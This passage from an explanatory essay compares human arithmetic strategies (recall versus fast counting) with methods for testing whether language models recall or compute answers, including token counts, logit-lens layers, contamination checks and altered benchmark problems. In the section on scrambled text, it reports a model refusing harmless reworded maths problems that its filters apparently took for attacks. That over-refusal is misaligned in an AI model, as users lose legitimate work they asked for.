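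Thevenot and Barrouillet replied in 2020 that Chen and Campbell had left out problems that mattered for the comparison, and that Campbell's model couldn't explain the results. Baroody, in *A Commentary on Chen and Campbell (2017)*, also argued that the evidence for pure retrieval was less clear than Chen and Campbell had claimed. He had proposed in the 1980s that adults add by fast, automatic procedures.

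If both theories can fit the average times, tests where their predictions differ are more useful. One such test is whether practice on one problem makes people faster at others that share its steps. This transfer occurs in alphabet arithmetic while people are still counting. Chen and a colleague looked for it in ordinary sums, in three experiments with 108 people. Practising 4 + 3 made people faster at 4 + 3 but not at 4 + 2 or 4 + 1. This favours retrieval, though perhaps not decisively, because adults have counted from 4 to 6 so many times that a little more practice may not help.

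Another test shows people the plus sign before the numbers. Fayol and Thevenot (2012) found that adults add faster when the sign appears 150 ms early. The sign alone can't bring an answer to mind, but it could prepare a general procedure. Showing the sign early made no difference for ties (such as 3 + 3) or for multiplication, which psychologists generally think people do from memory. Poletti, Díaz-Barriga Yáñez and colleagues (2023), in *The development of simple addition problem solving in children*, used the same effect to estimate that counting becomes automatic at around age 13.

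Andras and Macizo (2026), in *Problem-size effect in 6 and 12-year-old children*, timed 61 first- and sixth-graders on single-digit sums. By sixth grade, response times no longer rose with the size of the sum for ties (such as 3 + 3), but they still did for other sums. Under the fast-counting theory, people solve very small sums differently from slightly larger ones. Andras and Macizo concluded that memory explained their results better than this theory did. But if counting only becomes automatic at about 13, the sixth-graders may have been too young for the study to test the theory.

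Brain imaging gives some support for fast counting. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* (2023) examined a brain region where activity already tracks problem size in 8- and 9-year-olds, who still often count. This effect grew with age, but only for sums with numbers up to 4. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the same region can be involved in more than one process.

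The size slope for very small sums seems real, but nobody has shown convincingly whether it comes from counting or from memory.

### Twenty-five days of alphabet arithmetic

Thevenot, Dewi and colleagues, in *Scrutinizing Patterns of Solution Times in Alphabet-arithmetic Tasks*, re-examined whether people stop counting after practising alphabet arithmetic. They trained 19 people for 25 sessions, about twice as many sessions as in Logan and Klapp's original experiment. The time added by each extra letter fell from 472 ms to 108 ms. Without the problems that added five, which Logan thought people had memorised deliberately, it was still 217 ms at the end of training. People can recite the alphabet faster than 217 ms per letter, so the participants had enough time to count.

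Six of them apparently did count to the end, with a final slope of 265 ms per letter. Another six showed a sudden break, after which they were consistently faster on the fives than on the fours. Three of these later had a similar break at the fours. The remaining seven had no consistent pattern. In a second experiment, which included sixes, the break came at the sixes instead. People seem to have memorised whichever problems took longest to count.

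This result is a problem for standard theories of mental arithmetic, which say that people memorise small problems first. It is easier to reconcile with Logan's race model, in which memory becomes faster than counting sooner for long counts than for short ones. Thevenot and colleagues accepted that their results didn't refute his whole theory.

Their second experiment may also overstate how common counting is, because they excluded three people whose slopes were flat from the first or second session. Even at the end of training, the slope was still over 200 ms, far above the 47 ms in ordinary addition. The experiments show that some people go on counting for weeks, but not that their counting becomes fast and unconscious, which Thevenot and colleagues think would take years.

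*A Computational Model of Basic Addition Solving* (2026) combines the two explanations. For each problem, the model estimates how long counting and retrieval would take and uses the faster one. Practice strengthens the stored answers and speeds up counting. Like the human learners, the model memorised larger problems first. It also reproduced the result of an experiment in which people relied more on memory after training on alternate letters (A, C, E) than after training on neighbouring ones (A, B, C). At the end of training, the model still used both strategies.

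### The trouble with averages

The average slope of 108 ms in the 25-session experiment poorly describes the six people who ended at 265 ms. Robert Siegler had warned about this problem with averages in *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies* (1987). Children's average times on small sums suggested that they always counted up from the larger number, but when he asked them after each sum how they had solved it, they reported doing so on only about a third of trials. On the others, they said they had remembered the answer, guessed, counted from one or broken the sum into easier parts. Their times fitted the counting-up model well on the trials where they reported counting up, and poorly on the rest.

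An average slope can therefore describe a process that nobody used. If Groen and Parkman were right about adults, the 20 ms slope came from averaging trials in which people retrieved the answer, which took the same time whatever the numbers, with a few trials in which they counted at 410 ms per step.

Dewi and colleagues argued that averaging had also produced a misleading sign of retrieval. A person who checks A + 4 = D by counting reaches D after three steps and could answer "false" without taking the fourth, but A + 4 = F gives her no chance to stop early. In 1999, Zbrodoff found that people rejected equations like A + 4 = D faster than equations like A + 4 = F at the start of training but not at the end, and she concluded that they had switched to memory.

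In the 25-session experiment, the overall difference also disappeared. For problems that added 2 or 3, participants were still about 160 ms faster at rejecting the earlier letter. For those that added 4 and 5, they were 116 and 19 ms slower, so the differences largely cancelled out. But the results for 4 and 5 were too variable to be statistically reliable, which weakens this explanation. A better objection is that even in the first session, people rejected A + 4 = D no faster than they accepted A + 4 = E, though they should have been faster if they were stopping early. They may simply have noticed that D was too close to A.

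### Asking people how they did it

Siegler's solution was to ask people about each problem separately. Researchers usually ask right after each answer, either offering a list of strategies or letting people describe what they did. In *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, two judges sorted children's descriptions into categories such as retrieval and counting, and agreed on 97% of problems. Their agreement shows that the descriptions were clear, but the children could still have been wrong about what they did.

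People's reports of how they got an answer are informative. The 51 students in the main analysis by Uittenhove and colleagues averaged 907 ms on sums they said they had retrieved and 1,407 ms on those they said they had worked out. Across the 81 sums, the percentage of students who reported retrieval predicted response times better than the size of the numbers did. In *Oscillatory electroencephalographic patterns of arithmetic problem solving in fourth graders*, children reported retrieval for small problems and calculation for large ones 88% of the time. Most psychologists would expect this pattern, but a child might also report calculation just because the numbers looked big.

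People's reports can also explain puzzling results. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* (2023) describes experiments in which people checked sums, sometimes while doing a second task. With the second task, fewer people reported counting and more reported retrieval. This switch, which Logan had anticipated, helped explain why the second task had not harmed their arithmetic.

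But people's accounts of how they solved a problem can depend on how they are asked. Kirk and Ashcraft showed in *Telling Stories* (2001) that people reported one kind of strategy more often when the instructions favoured it. Asking for reports can also change how people solve the problems.

Uittenhove and colleagues tried to avoid this by collecting reports a week after the timed trials. This kept the reporting from affecting the response times, but a student's single report about 3 + 2 then had to cover six attempts from the week before. If she had counted in some attempts and remembered the answer in others, the report couldn't show it.

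Even an honest and careful person may be unable to tell retrieval from very fast counting. The instructions in that study described retrieval as remembering an answer "that comes spontaneously to your mind". If people can count unconsciously, the result will also seem to come spontaneously, so they will be following the instructions when they report retrieval. Repeating the survey won't reveal this mistake if everyone makes it, because the rates will still agree. In *Give or Take* (2025), people reported retrieving 63% of additions, and the researchers were reassured that earlier studies had found similar rates.

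Researchers can try to identify strategies without asking people how they got their answers. *Uncovering Latent Cognitive, Metacognitive, and Neural Bases of Problem-Solving Deficits in Children* (2026) used a statistical model to estimate, from speed and accuracy, whether a child solved each sum by counting, remembering the answer or breaking the sum into parts. This avoids the bias that comes from asking, but it relies on assumptions about how speed and accuracy differ between strategies. Counting that is as fast as remembering would be hard for any such model to identify.

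Neither fast answers nor response times that barely rise with problem size can distinguish memory from a procedure that practice has made very fast. What we can infer from response times depends on what we know about the steps behind them. Groen and Parkman ruled out counting in adults because 20 ms seemed too short for a step, but they estimated the length of a step from silent speech. That estimate doesn't apply if people can count without words.

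A person's own account, like a language model's chain of thought, is useful but needs checking against other evidence. If someone says she remembered the answer to 4 + 3, a researcher can test whether practising that sum also makes her faster at 4 + 2. If it does, she was probably counting, even if she believes she remembered.

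## Does a language model have anything like a reaction time?

Alphabet arithmetic works as a test on people because counting five letters takes longer than counting two. Timing a language model's replies, however, shows little about how it got its answers. The model carries out much the same operations in a forward pass whether the question is 7 × 8 or 47 × 23, so every token takes roughly the same time. The total time depends mainly on how many tokens the model writes and how busy the server is. At 10 ms per token, a 300-token reply takes 3 seconds, but if other users' requests slow the server to 20 ms per token, the same reply takes 6 seconds.

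Researchers therefore use other measures, such as the number of tokens in the chain of thought or the layer at which the answer becomes readable within a single forward pass.

### Counting reasoning tokens

The best-known comparison with people is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025), from Evelina Fedorenko's laboratory at MIT. The researchers gave the same problems to people and to DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, then timed the people and counted the model's reasoning tokens. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains that they counted tokens because the model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the problem. The seven tasks ranged from arithmetic to ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another and applies it to a new grid.

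The model produced more tokens on the problems that took people longer. The strength of this match is measured by a correlation, *r*, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together in a perfect straight line. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the average correlation within a task as 0.57 and the correlation between task averages as 0.97. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gives the range within single tasks as 0.34 to 0.89, and it found a similar match when people and models judged content moderation dilemmas.

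The 0.97 correlation rests on only seven points, with quick arithmetic at one end and slow ARC puzzles at the other, so it is less impressive than it looks. The correlations within tasks are more useful for telling recall from computation because they compare problems of the same kind, as a size slope does. A correlation of 0.57 means token counts account for about a third of the variation in human times.

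Part of any such match could come from the length of the question, since people take longer to read a long question and a model may write more about it. Arthur (2026) controlled for length in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. He gave 120 people short stories with the middle missing and asked which of two explanations fitted better. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers later have to make something seem like part of the act. The right explanation is that his phone rang during a performance. With length controlled for, the correlations for seven reasoning models ran from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model told to think step by step, had a correlation of 0.20, and R1's lead over it was not statistically reliable.

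Arthur chose stories because the form of a logic puzzle can reveal how hard it is. A model could learn that puzzles beginning "Some A are not B" are usually hard and write more about them without doing more work. Stories have no such formal markers, though their wording might still hint at their difficulty. Arthur also accepts that the models may have seen these stories in training.

He also found that a single run is a noisy measurement. When he let GPT-OSS-20B, a small open reasoning model, vary its output and averaged 25 runs, its correlation with human times rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Psychologists average over many people for the same reason.

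### Do more tokens mean more computation?

These correlations show that reasoning models write more when solving problems that people find hard. Several critics replied in PNAS, which published the MIT study, that the correlations are little help in working out what the extra tokens do. Dujmović objected that two systems can behave alike without working alike. Vankov and colleagues changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, which is meant to control how much the model reasons, and found that this barely changed its accuracy on five of six tasks. They also found long chains of thought for problems as easy as 2 + 2, and suspected that the model had learned to be wordy. De Varda and colleagues answered that they were reporting a regularity in how much reasoning different problems require, and had not claimed that people and models use the same algorithm. Hu and Wang summarise the exchange.

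Hu and Wang tested whether the match with people depends on the effort setting. They ran two GPT-OSS models at low, medium and high effort on six of the tasks. The match hardly changed, with a correlation between task averages of about 0.89 at all three settings. But the setting also barely changed the number of tokens, and on arithmetic it made practically no difference. Hu and Wang had written beforehand that an unchanged match would be uninformative if the manipulation failed. They then interpreted the failure as evidence that the setting acts as a ceiling on length, and that training has already fixed how the model divides its tokens among problems. That may be right, but the experiment can't show that the match would survive a real change in effort.

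Their arithmetic comparisons are better evidence. They compared easier problems with harder ones, such as sums with three numbers instead of two, two digits instead of one, or a carry instead of none. The models wrote more tokens for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people when the problem was written in digits but not when it was written in words, and the larger model's token counts showed the same pattern. Wordiness alone would not explain why a model writes more when a sum involves a carry.

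Even so, a token count measures how much the model writes, which may differ from how much work it needs to reach the answer. A model that recalls a product may still write out the multiplication, which takes more text for larger numbers. The count also includes whatever the model writes after it has settled on an answer.

In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer from scratch on 500,000 mazes, together with records of how A\*, a standard search algorithm, had solved them. The number of operations A\* needed gave them an exact measure of how much work each maze required. On new mazes from the same generator, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and the length of its reasoning roughly followed the length of the A\* search. On mazes from a different generator, the relationship disappeared. On grids with no walls, the easiest possible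 problems, the model solved 5 of 100 and sometimes generated text until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

Palod and colleagues concluded that length tracks difficulty only near the training data, and that it does so through approximate recall. The first conclusion follows from the data, at least for this model, which only imitated records of searches. Large reasoning models also learn partly from rewards for correct answers. The recall explanation is doubtful, because a model that solves 80% of mazes it has never seen can't be repeating stored paths. It more likely learned a method that breaks down on mazes unlike those it trained on.

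The open grids also show that models often write at length when they are failing. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the MIT data and found that on ARC puzzles, failed chains of thought were about twice as long as successful ones. When people attempted the same puzzle, however, successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones, probably because some people gave up early. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the model result compares different models, not repeated attempts by one model. Still, an evaluator measuring a size slope should use only correct answers, because otherwise a slope could appear just because larger problems cause more failures.

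Token counts also don't add up the way a simple measure of work should. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes tests of ten reasoning models, most of which wrote more on harder tasks. But when the researchers combined pairs of math problems into single questions, every model's reasoning effort differed substantially from what they expected.

### Long reasoning that helps a model remember

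Questions that need almost no computation give the clearest reason not to equate length with computation. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 1,000 factual questions from each of two collections, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. A typical question is what year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Either the model has stored the year or it hasn't, and there is nothing to work out.

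Gekhman and colleagues sampled up to 100 answers to each question and estimated pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* answers is right. Pass@*k* was still higher with reasoning for every model on both collections, and in some cases nearly twice as high. If reasoning helped by breaking questions into parts, it should have helped most on the SimpleQA-Verified questions that need several steps. The researchers found no sign of this, though there were too few such questions for a firm conclusion.

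They then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the phrase "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 0.206 without reasoning to 0.262 with this filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 0.457 to 0.554 on EntityQuestions. To test whether the model simply works better in its reasoning mode, whatever the text, they also tried the phrase just once. That helped less than the repeated phrase, so the extra length itself matters. In the Pennington example, the model wrongly answered 2019 without reasoning and was also wrong with the single phrase, but it gave the correct year, 2018, with the long filler.

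Meaningless text can help because the model still runs every filler token through all its layers. Later tokens can use the internal results, which gives the model more computation to retrieve a fact before it answers. But filler doesn't let the model write down an intermediate result, such as 940, and continue from it. The extra computation happens in parallel, so the number of layers still limits how many steps can follow one another. Adding more filler also eventually stops helping. On SimpleQA-Verified, performance improved up to about 2,000 tokens and declined from about 4,000.

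Filler never did as well as real reasoning on pass@*k*, so the content of the reasoning must matter too. Gekhman and colleagues found few logical steps in the chains of thought but many related facts. They suggested that writing these facts makes the answer easier to retrieve, much as thinking of an actor's films can bring back his name. They call this factual priming. To test it, they extracted the facts from each chain of thought, deleted any that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of similar length. With reasoning switched on, the list of facts alone did as well as full reasoning on EntityQuestions and was much shorter.

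One of their examples is a question about the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. It also answered correctly when given the list with Birendra's place in it removed. When given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. This example is less purely a case of priming than Gekhman and colleagues suggest, because listing the kings up to the tenth is much like counting from E to J. The list would also help the model name the ninth king.

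Priming can also mislead a model. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of chains of thought containing only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 32.2% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions probably cause both false facts and wrong answers, which explains part of the gap, but a smaller gap remained among chains of thought for the same question.

A long chain of thought can therefore be part of retrieval. This weakens total length as evidence of computation more than it weakens the size slope. A model that has stored E + 5 = J may need a lot of text to recall it, but there is no obvious reason it should need more than for E + 2 = G, unless the larger problem appeared less often in training.

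### Reading the answer layer by layer

A model that answers immediately has no reasoning tokens to count, but its layers still work in order. For each token in the text, the model holds a long list of numbers called a hidden state, and every layer updates it. After the last layer, the program multiplies the hidden state by a fixed grid of weights, the unembedding matrix, to give each possible next token a score, and then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this last operation to an earlier layer:

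*p*ₗ = softmax(Norm(*h*ₗ) *W*)

Here *h*ₗ is the hidden state after layer *l*, Norm rescales it, *W* is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual output. At an earlier layer, it gives roughly what the model would output if the remaining layers did nothing. If "Canberra" first ranks first at layer 24 of 32 and stays first through the last layer, an evaluator can take 24 as the model's reaction time.

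Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, call a measure of this kind the time to decision, meaning the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead of a particular wrong one. They applied it to 18 language models, using questions that included the capitals of countries and American states. The time to decision generally came later when the wrong answer was tempting, as Chicago is for the capital of Illinois. In the middle layers of one mid-sized model, OLMo-2 13B, the tempting city led before the correct one overtook it. Measures of how the probabilities changed from layer to layer also helped to predict people's accuracy and response times better than the models' final outputs did alone.

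Naming a capital is a matter of recall, so these results show that depth varies even among recalled answers. A late answer may mean that two memories competed. Campbell explains the size slope in adult addition in the same way, arguing that larger sums face more competition from related answers.

Multi-step questions allow a more direct comparison. *MicroLens* (2026) tested one model on single facts, answers that required two facts (such as identifying Australia before naming its capital), serial questions, and ordering puzzles. It used the lens to look for the answer in the question itself, before the model had written any reasoning.

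| Type of question | Correct answers readable before any reasoning | Median layer, when readable |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 89% | 25 |
| Several facts in a chain | 39% | 26 |
| Serial | 53% | 25 |
| Ordering puzzle | 7% | not reported |

The layers are almost identical. If depth measured reaction time, two-step questions should have taken clearly more layers than one-step questions, but they took only one more. A second lens, the J-lens, which researchers fit to a model using sample text, gave a median layer of 24 for all three types of question. The medians leave out every question whose answer never became readable, and those were probably the ones that needed the most steps. The share of readable answers therefore separates the types of question much better than the layer does.

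The layers also don't necessarily show the steps of a computation in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) found that the final answer to a multi-step question often became readable at the same layer as the intermediate facts, or at an earlier one. The answer was readable at the end of the question, and the intermediate facts were readable where the question mentioned its subject. In Llama 3, the final answer to four-step questions appeared at an earlier layer than the first intermediate fact. If the model simply found each fact before using it to find the next, the intermediate facts would appear first.

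### What a lens can miss

Some of these puzzles may come from the lens. It treats a hidden state as ready for output, but a middle layer may hold the answer in a form that only later layers convert into a word. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports such a delay for sums of two three-digit numbers. The logit lens did not rank the correct answer first until between layers 23 and 31, while probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from hidden states, could identify sums with high accuracy from about layers 16 to 19. An evaluator using only the lens would have overestimated the model's reaction time by several layers.

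*Probing for Reading Times* (2026), which used hidden states to predict people's eye movements, similarly warns that a difference between layers may reflect how easily a particular method can read them rather than what they contain. This matters for comparing recall with computation, because a model may put remembered names into output form earlier than it does sums.

The tuned lens is meant to fix the problem with a separately trained translator for each layer. But each translator learns to match the model's final output, which biases it towards the eventual answer and away from intermediate values, as *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) points out. The tuned lens is therefore a poor tool for finding an intermediate result such as 940 when a model multiplies 47 by 23. Hu and colleagues got similar results with both lenses, which is reassuring about their findings on capitals.

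An early answer may also be only a first guess. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes models as guessing in early layers and refining the guess later, so the evaluator should wait until the correct answer becomes the model's top prediction and remains so. The paper also found that when a recalled fact takes several tokens to write, the later tokens need less processing than the first. Comparing the first token of one answer with the second token of another would therefore be misleading.

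### The solution layer

A vision study provides a useful example of how to measure depth. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) showed people three images, two of the same object from different angles and one of a different object, and asked which was the odd one out. They gave the same images to VGGT, a vision model with 24 layers in the part they measured. At each layer, they compared the model's internal representations of the images and took the least similar image as the model's choice. The solution layer is the earliest layer at which this choice is correct and stays correct in all later layers.

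Bonnen and colleagues compare hidden states with each other instead of translating them into words, which avoids some of the trouble with lenses. The solution layer also had a correlation of 0.80 with human reaction times, and each additional layer corresponded to about 31 ms of additional human reaction time.

That correlation is between averages over groups of trials, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual trials. When Bonnen and colleagues also controlled for the model's confidence, the correlation fell to 0.16, which was still statistically reliable, so depth adds a little to a general measure of difficulty. They note that people move their eyes between the images while VGGT makes a single pass, and that the match may come from shared task demands rather than a shared method. To distinguish recall from computation, an evaluator would also need to compare familiar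 and unfamiliar problems, which this study didn't set out to do.

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) combines depth and token count by measuring the share of tokens in a chain of thought whose predictions keep changing until the deeper layers. This share correlated strongly with accuracy on difficult mathematics and science questions. The measure should discount padding, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. But the repeated phrase in *Thinking to Recall* helped the model remember, so tokens that look shallow by this measure can still be useful.

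### A size slope for a model

An evaluator could, for example, apply these measures to alphabet arithmetic. Suppose she continues a model's training on equations that add 2, 3, 4 or 5 to the letters A to J, showing it every equation equally often, and holds out the corresponding equations for K to T. She then tests the model in two ways, using only correct answers in both. In the first test, she lets it reason and counts the tokens, averaged over many runs. In the second, she makes it answer immediately and finds the layer from which the correct letter remains the model's top prediction.

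The numbers in this table are invented.

| Number added | Tokens, trained letters | Tokens, untrained letters | Layer, trained letters | Layer, untrained letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 30 | 20 | 22 |
| 3 | 20 | 38 | 20 | 24 |
| 4 | 22 | 47 | 21 | 25 |
| 5 | 21 | 55 | 20 | 27 |
| **Slope per letter counted** | **0.2** | **8.4** | **0.1** | **1.6** |

The slopes come from fitting a straight line to each column. She can also fit both token columns at once, with *n* for the number added and *U* equal to 1 for untrained letters and 0 for trained ones:

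tokens = 20.3 + 0.2*n* − 7.2*U* + 8.2*nU*

For trained letters, the last two terms are zero and the slope is 0.2. For untrained letters, the slope is 0.2 + 8.2, or 8.4. The 8.2 matters most because it measures how much steeper the slope is when the model can't have stored the answers during this training. With real data, she would check that this difference is larger than the variation between runs could explain.

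This pattern would suggest that the model counts through the untrained letters and recalls the trained ones, as Logan and Klapp's participants apparently did. Finding it in both measures would be stronger evidence than finding it in one, because they have different sources of error. The token slope can come from a habit of writing out the letters, even when the model already has the answer. The layer slope depends on the lens rather than on written text.

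If both groups of letters had steep token slopes, the model might be counting in both cases, or it might be recalling the trained answers and writing out the count anyway. The layer slopes could help decide which. If they were flat for the trained letters, the model would probably be recalling those answers and writing out the count from habit.

Flat slopes for both groups would be harder to interpret. A model might turn E into 5, add 5 to get 10, and turn 10 into J, which takes the same number of steps whatever the number added. If it got the untrained letters right with a flat slope, it would be computing without counting, and a flat slope for the trained letters would no longer be evidence of recall. The test therefore needs untrained letters even when the slope for the trained ones looks perfectly flat.

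The evaluator would also have to rule out other explanations. The letters K to T might be harder for the model than A to J, so she should train a second copy of the model on K to T and test it on A to J. The original training data may contain alphabet equations, perhaps from psychology papers. She could avoid that problem by inventing a new order for the letters and giving it in the prompt.

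## Does the model still succeed when the problem is new or changed?

Rickard's participants made far more errors on new problems than on the ones they had practised. This kind of comparison is called a transfer test. It requires only a model's answers, so an evaluator can run it on any model, including one whose layers and reasoning text are hidden. But the evaluator first has to find out what the model has seen, or change the problem enough that previous exposure no longer matters.

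### Finding out what a model has seen

The most direct way to check whether a model has seen a question before is to search its training data, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with Olmo 3. Most developers keep their training data private, so evaluators often search the web instead. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They flagged a question if the top five search results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences, and 13.8% of the questions met this test. The real share of questions in a model's training data could be higher, since five search results cover very little of the web, or lower, since the model may never have trained on those pages.

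Another test is to show a model the beginning of a problem and see whether it can continue it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) did this with MATH-500, a public set of mathematics problems. Given the first 60% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, correctly reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems. Given the first 40%, it reproduced the rest for 39.2%, while another model did so for 0.6%. The missing text can't be that predictable, so Qwen had almost certainly trained on many of the problems. Given the first 80%, it also answered 63.8% of the problems correctly.

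*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) describes a similar test in which researchers deleted only the question from word problems. Some models still got many answers right, and wrote the same reasoning as they had for the full problems. Guessing probably explains part of this, because the obvious question about 23 boxes of 47 pens is how many pens there are.

Reddy and Karmakar also hid one of the wrong options in each MMLU question, told the model which option was correct, and asked it to write the missing one. On average, six models reproduced the exact wording 14.2% of the time and at least half of the words 45.8% of the time. In a second task, the models filled in a long word missing from the question and got it right 47.4% of the time. The models passed at least one of the two tasks on 72.5% of questions, and Reddy and Karmakar concluded that the models had memorised most of the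 questions.

This conclusion is too strong. The baseline was random guessing, but language models are trained to predict words from context, so they should do far better than chance even on questions they have never seen. Wrong options also tend to follow patterns. If the other three options are 2, 4 and 8, the missing one may well be 16. A fair comparison would use the same two tasks with unpublished questions.

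*Reasoning or Recall?* includes a control like this. Researchers gave four models tables of values from mathematical functions and asked them to estimate, for example, where each function was lowest. They didn't name the functions and told the models not to guess which ones they were. Some answers on standard test functions were correct to several decimal places, far more precise than the data allowed, but this never happened on a function the researchers had composed themselves. The overly precise answers are evidence that the models had seen the standard functions before and also recalled the answers, because they couldn't have computed them from the tables.

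Usually, though, the fact that a model has seen a problem in training doesn't prove that it recalls the answer. Someone who once saw 47 × 23 in a textbook may still have to multiply. Training on a problem can also teach a method for solving it. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) trained two models further on logic puzzles. The models memorised many of the puzzles, meaning that they solved them but often failed slightly altered versions. They also got better at puzzles they hadn't trained on, and this improvement grew as they memorised more.

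A model can answer some questions only by recall. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of an MMLU item that asks for the name of a logical fallacy. Nobody could work out the name without having seen it before, so we can't learn whether the model can compute from a transfer test on such a question.

### What different changes test

Evaluators change problems in several ways, and for each change, a model that recalls the answer should perform differently from one that computes it. Suppose the original problem is "A shop has 23 boxes of 47 pens. How many pens does it have?", with 1,081 as one of four options.

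| Change | Example | If the model recalls the answer | If the model computes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording | "Each of a shop's 23 boxes holds 47 pens" | Right, unless its memory depends on the exact words | Right |
| New numbers | 24 boxes | 1,081 or another wrong answer | 1,128 |
| Replaced option | "None of the other answers" instead of 1,081 | Often a wrong number | "None of the other answers" |
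| New rule | 14 + 57 in base 9 | 71, the usual answer | 72 |
| New problem | A problem nobody has solved before | No answer to recall | Right, if it finds a method |

In base 9, each place is worth nine times the one to its right. To add 14 and 57, you add 4 and 7 to get eleven, which is one nine and two, so you write 2 and carry 1. Then 1 + 5 + 1 is 7, and the answer is 72. A model that recalls the base-10 answer will say 71, but so will a model that computes the sum using the only method it knows, base-10 addition. A new rule can therefore make both models fail, while new numbers make only the first one fail.

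These predictions assume that the change makes the problem no harder, which is often false.

### New wording

Rewording is the weakest test, because a model can still answer a reworded question from memory. In *Beyond Math*, a study of questions about stories, Jiang and Ferraro (2026) use psychology's distinction between verbatim memory, which keeps the exact words, and gist memory, which keeps the meaning. Accuracy fell by up to 45.2% when they limited the models' access to verbatim memory. Rewording a test question interferes with verbatim memory but leaves gist memory available.

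Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions from six subjects in two ways. One version paraphrased the whole question. The other referred to the question's main subject indirectly, for example as "the author of *Hamlet*" instead of "Shakespeare". The six models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. By these averages, scores fell 7.0 points on the indirect versions, but the breakdown by subject puts the original average at 66.0%, which makes the drop 11.5 points. Both figures should come from the same answers, so they can't both be right.

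The details are also hard to interpret. Scores in law and ethics fell most, by 19.8 points each, but with about 17 questions per subject, that is a drop of only three or four questions per model. GPT-4o scored 8.9 points higher on the paraphrases than on the originals, perhaps because it had written the paraphrases. An indirect reference such as "the author of *Hamlet*" also adds a step, because the model must first identify Shakespeare, so even a model that computed all its answers could lose points.

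Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made 4,473 altered versions of 100 school mathematics problems, with more careful, automatic checks that paraphrases and other harmless changes had kept the meaning. Of the four models tested, the stronger ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, coped well with paraphrases, misspellings and odd formatting. All four did much worse when the text included contradictory instructions, but that tests which instructions a model follows more than what it remembers.

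Scrambled text is a more extreme kind of rewording. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) altered problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing every word or writing the text in a zigzag. They told the model how to decode the problems that needed it. Accuracy fell by an average of only 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, but mainly because Claude refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack.

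Performance fell much more for smaller open models. Qwen3-30B's fell by 47% on average, and it solved nothing when the letters of two problems alternated. Models read text in tokens, which makes individual letters hard to handle, and a model that can't read a problem can't recall or compute its answer. So the drop isn't good evidence that Qwen3-30B had been recalling answers. GPT-5.4's success doesn't show that it computed its answers either. The answers hadn't changed, so once it had decoded a familiar problem, it could have remembered the answer.

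### New numbers

Changing the numbers is a better test because the stored answer becomes wrong. The best-known example is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. The 25 models tested were less accurate on the new versions, and the researchers took this as evidence that the models couldn't genuinely reason.

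That conclusion hasn't held up well. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) tested 20 of the models again. A hard problem is likely to be hard in every version, so fifty versions of one problem aren't fifty independent pieces of evidence. After accounting for this, the paper found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only 8 of the 20.

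Długosz and colleagues also noticed that the new versions tended to have larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder. After they controlled for this, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. The drop for one small model, phi-2, disappeared when it wrote code and a computer did the arithmetic, so it had probably understood the problems and made arithmetic mistakes. The researchers found an explanation other than patterns learned in training for all but two of the models.

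The test used only 100 original problems, so it could easily have missed small drops in the other 12 models. The retest also covered only models that are now old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters. Still, the original results can't support a general claim that language models recite instead of reasoning.

*GSM-Symbolic* also reported that adding one irrelevant clause to a problem cut accuracy by up to 65%. Newer models seem much less affected. When Golsefid added irrelevant sentences to the same 100 problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash handled them well, though the weaker GPT-4o-mini didn't.

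### Replacing the right answer

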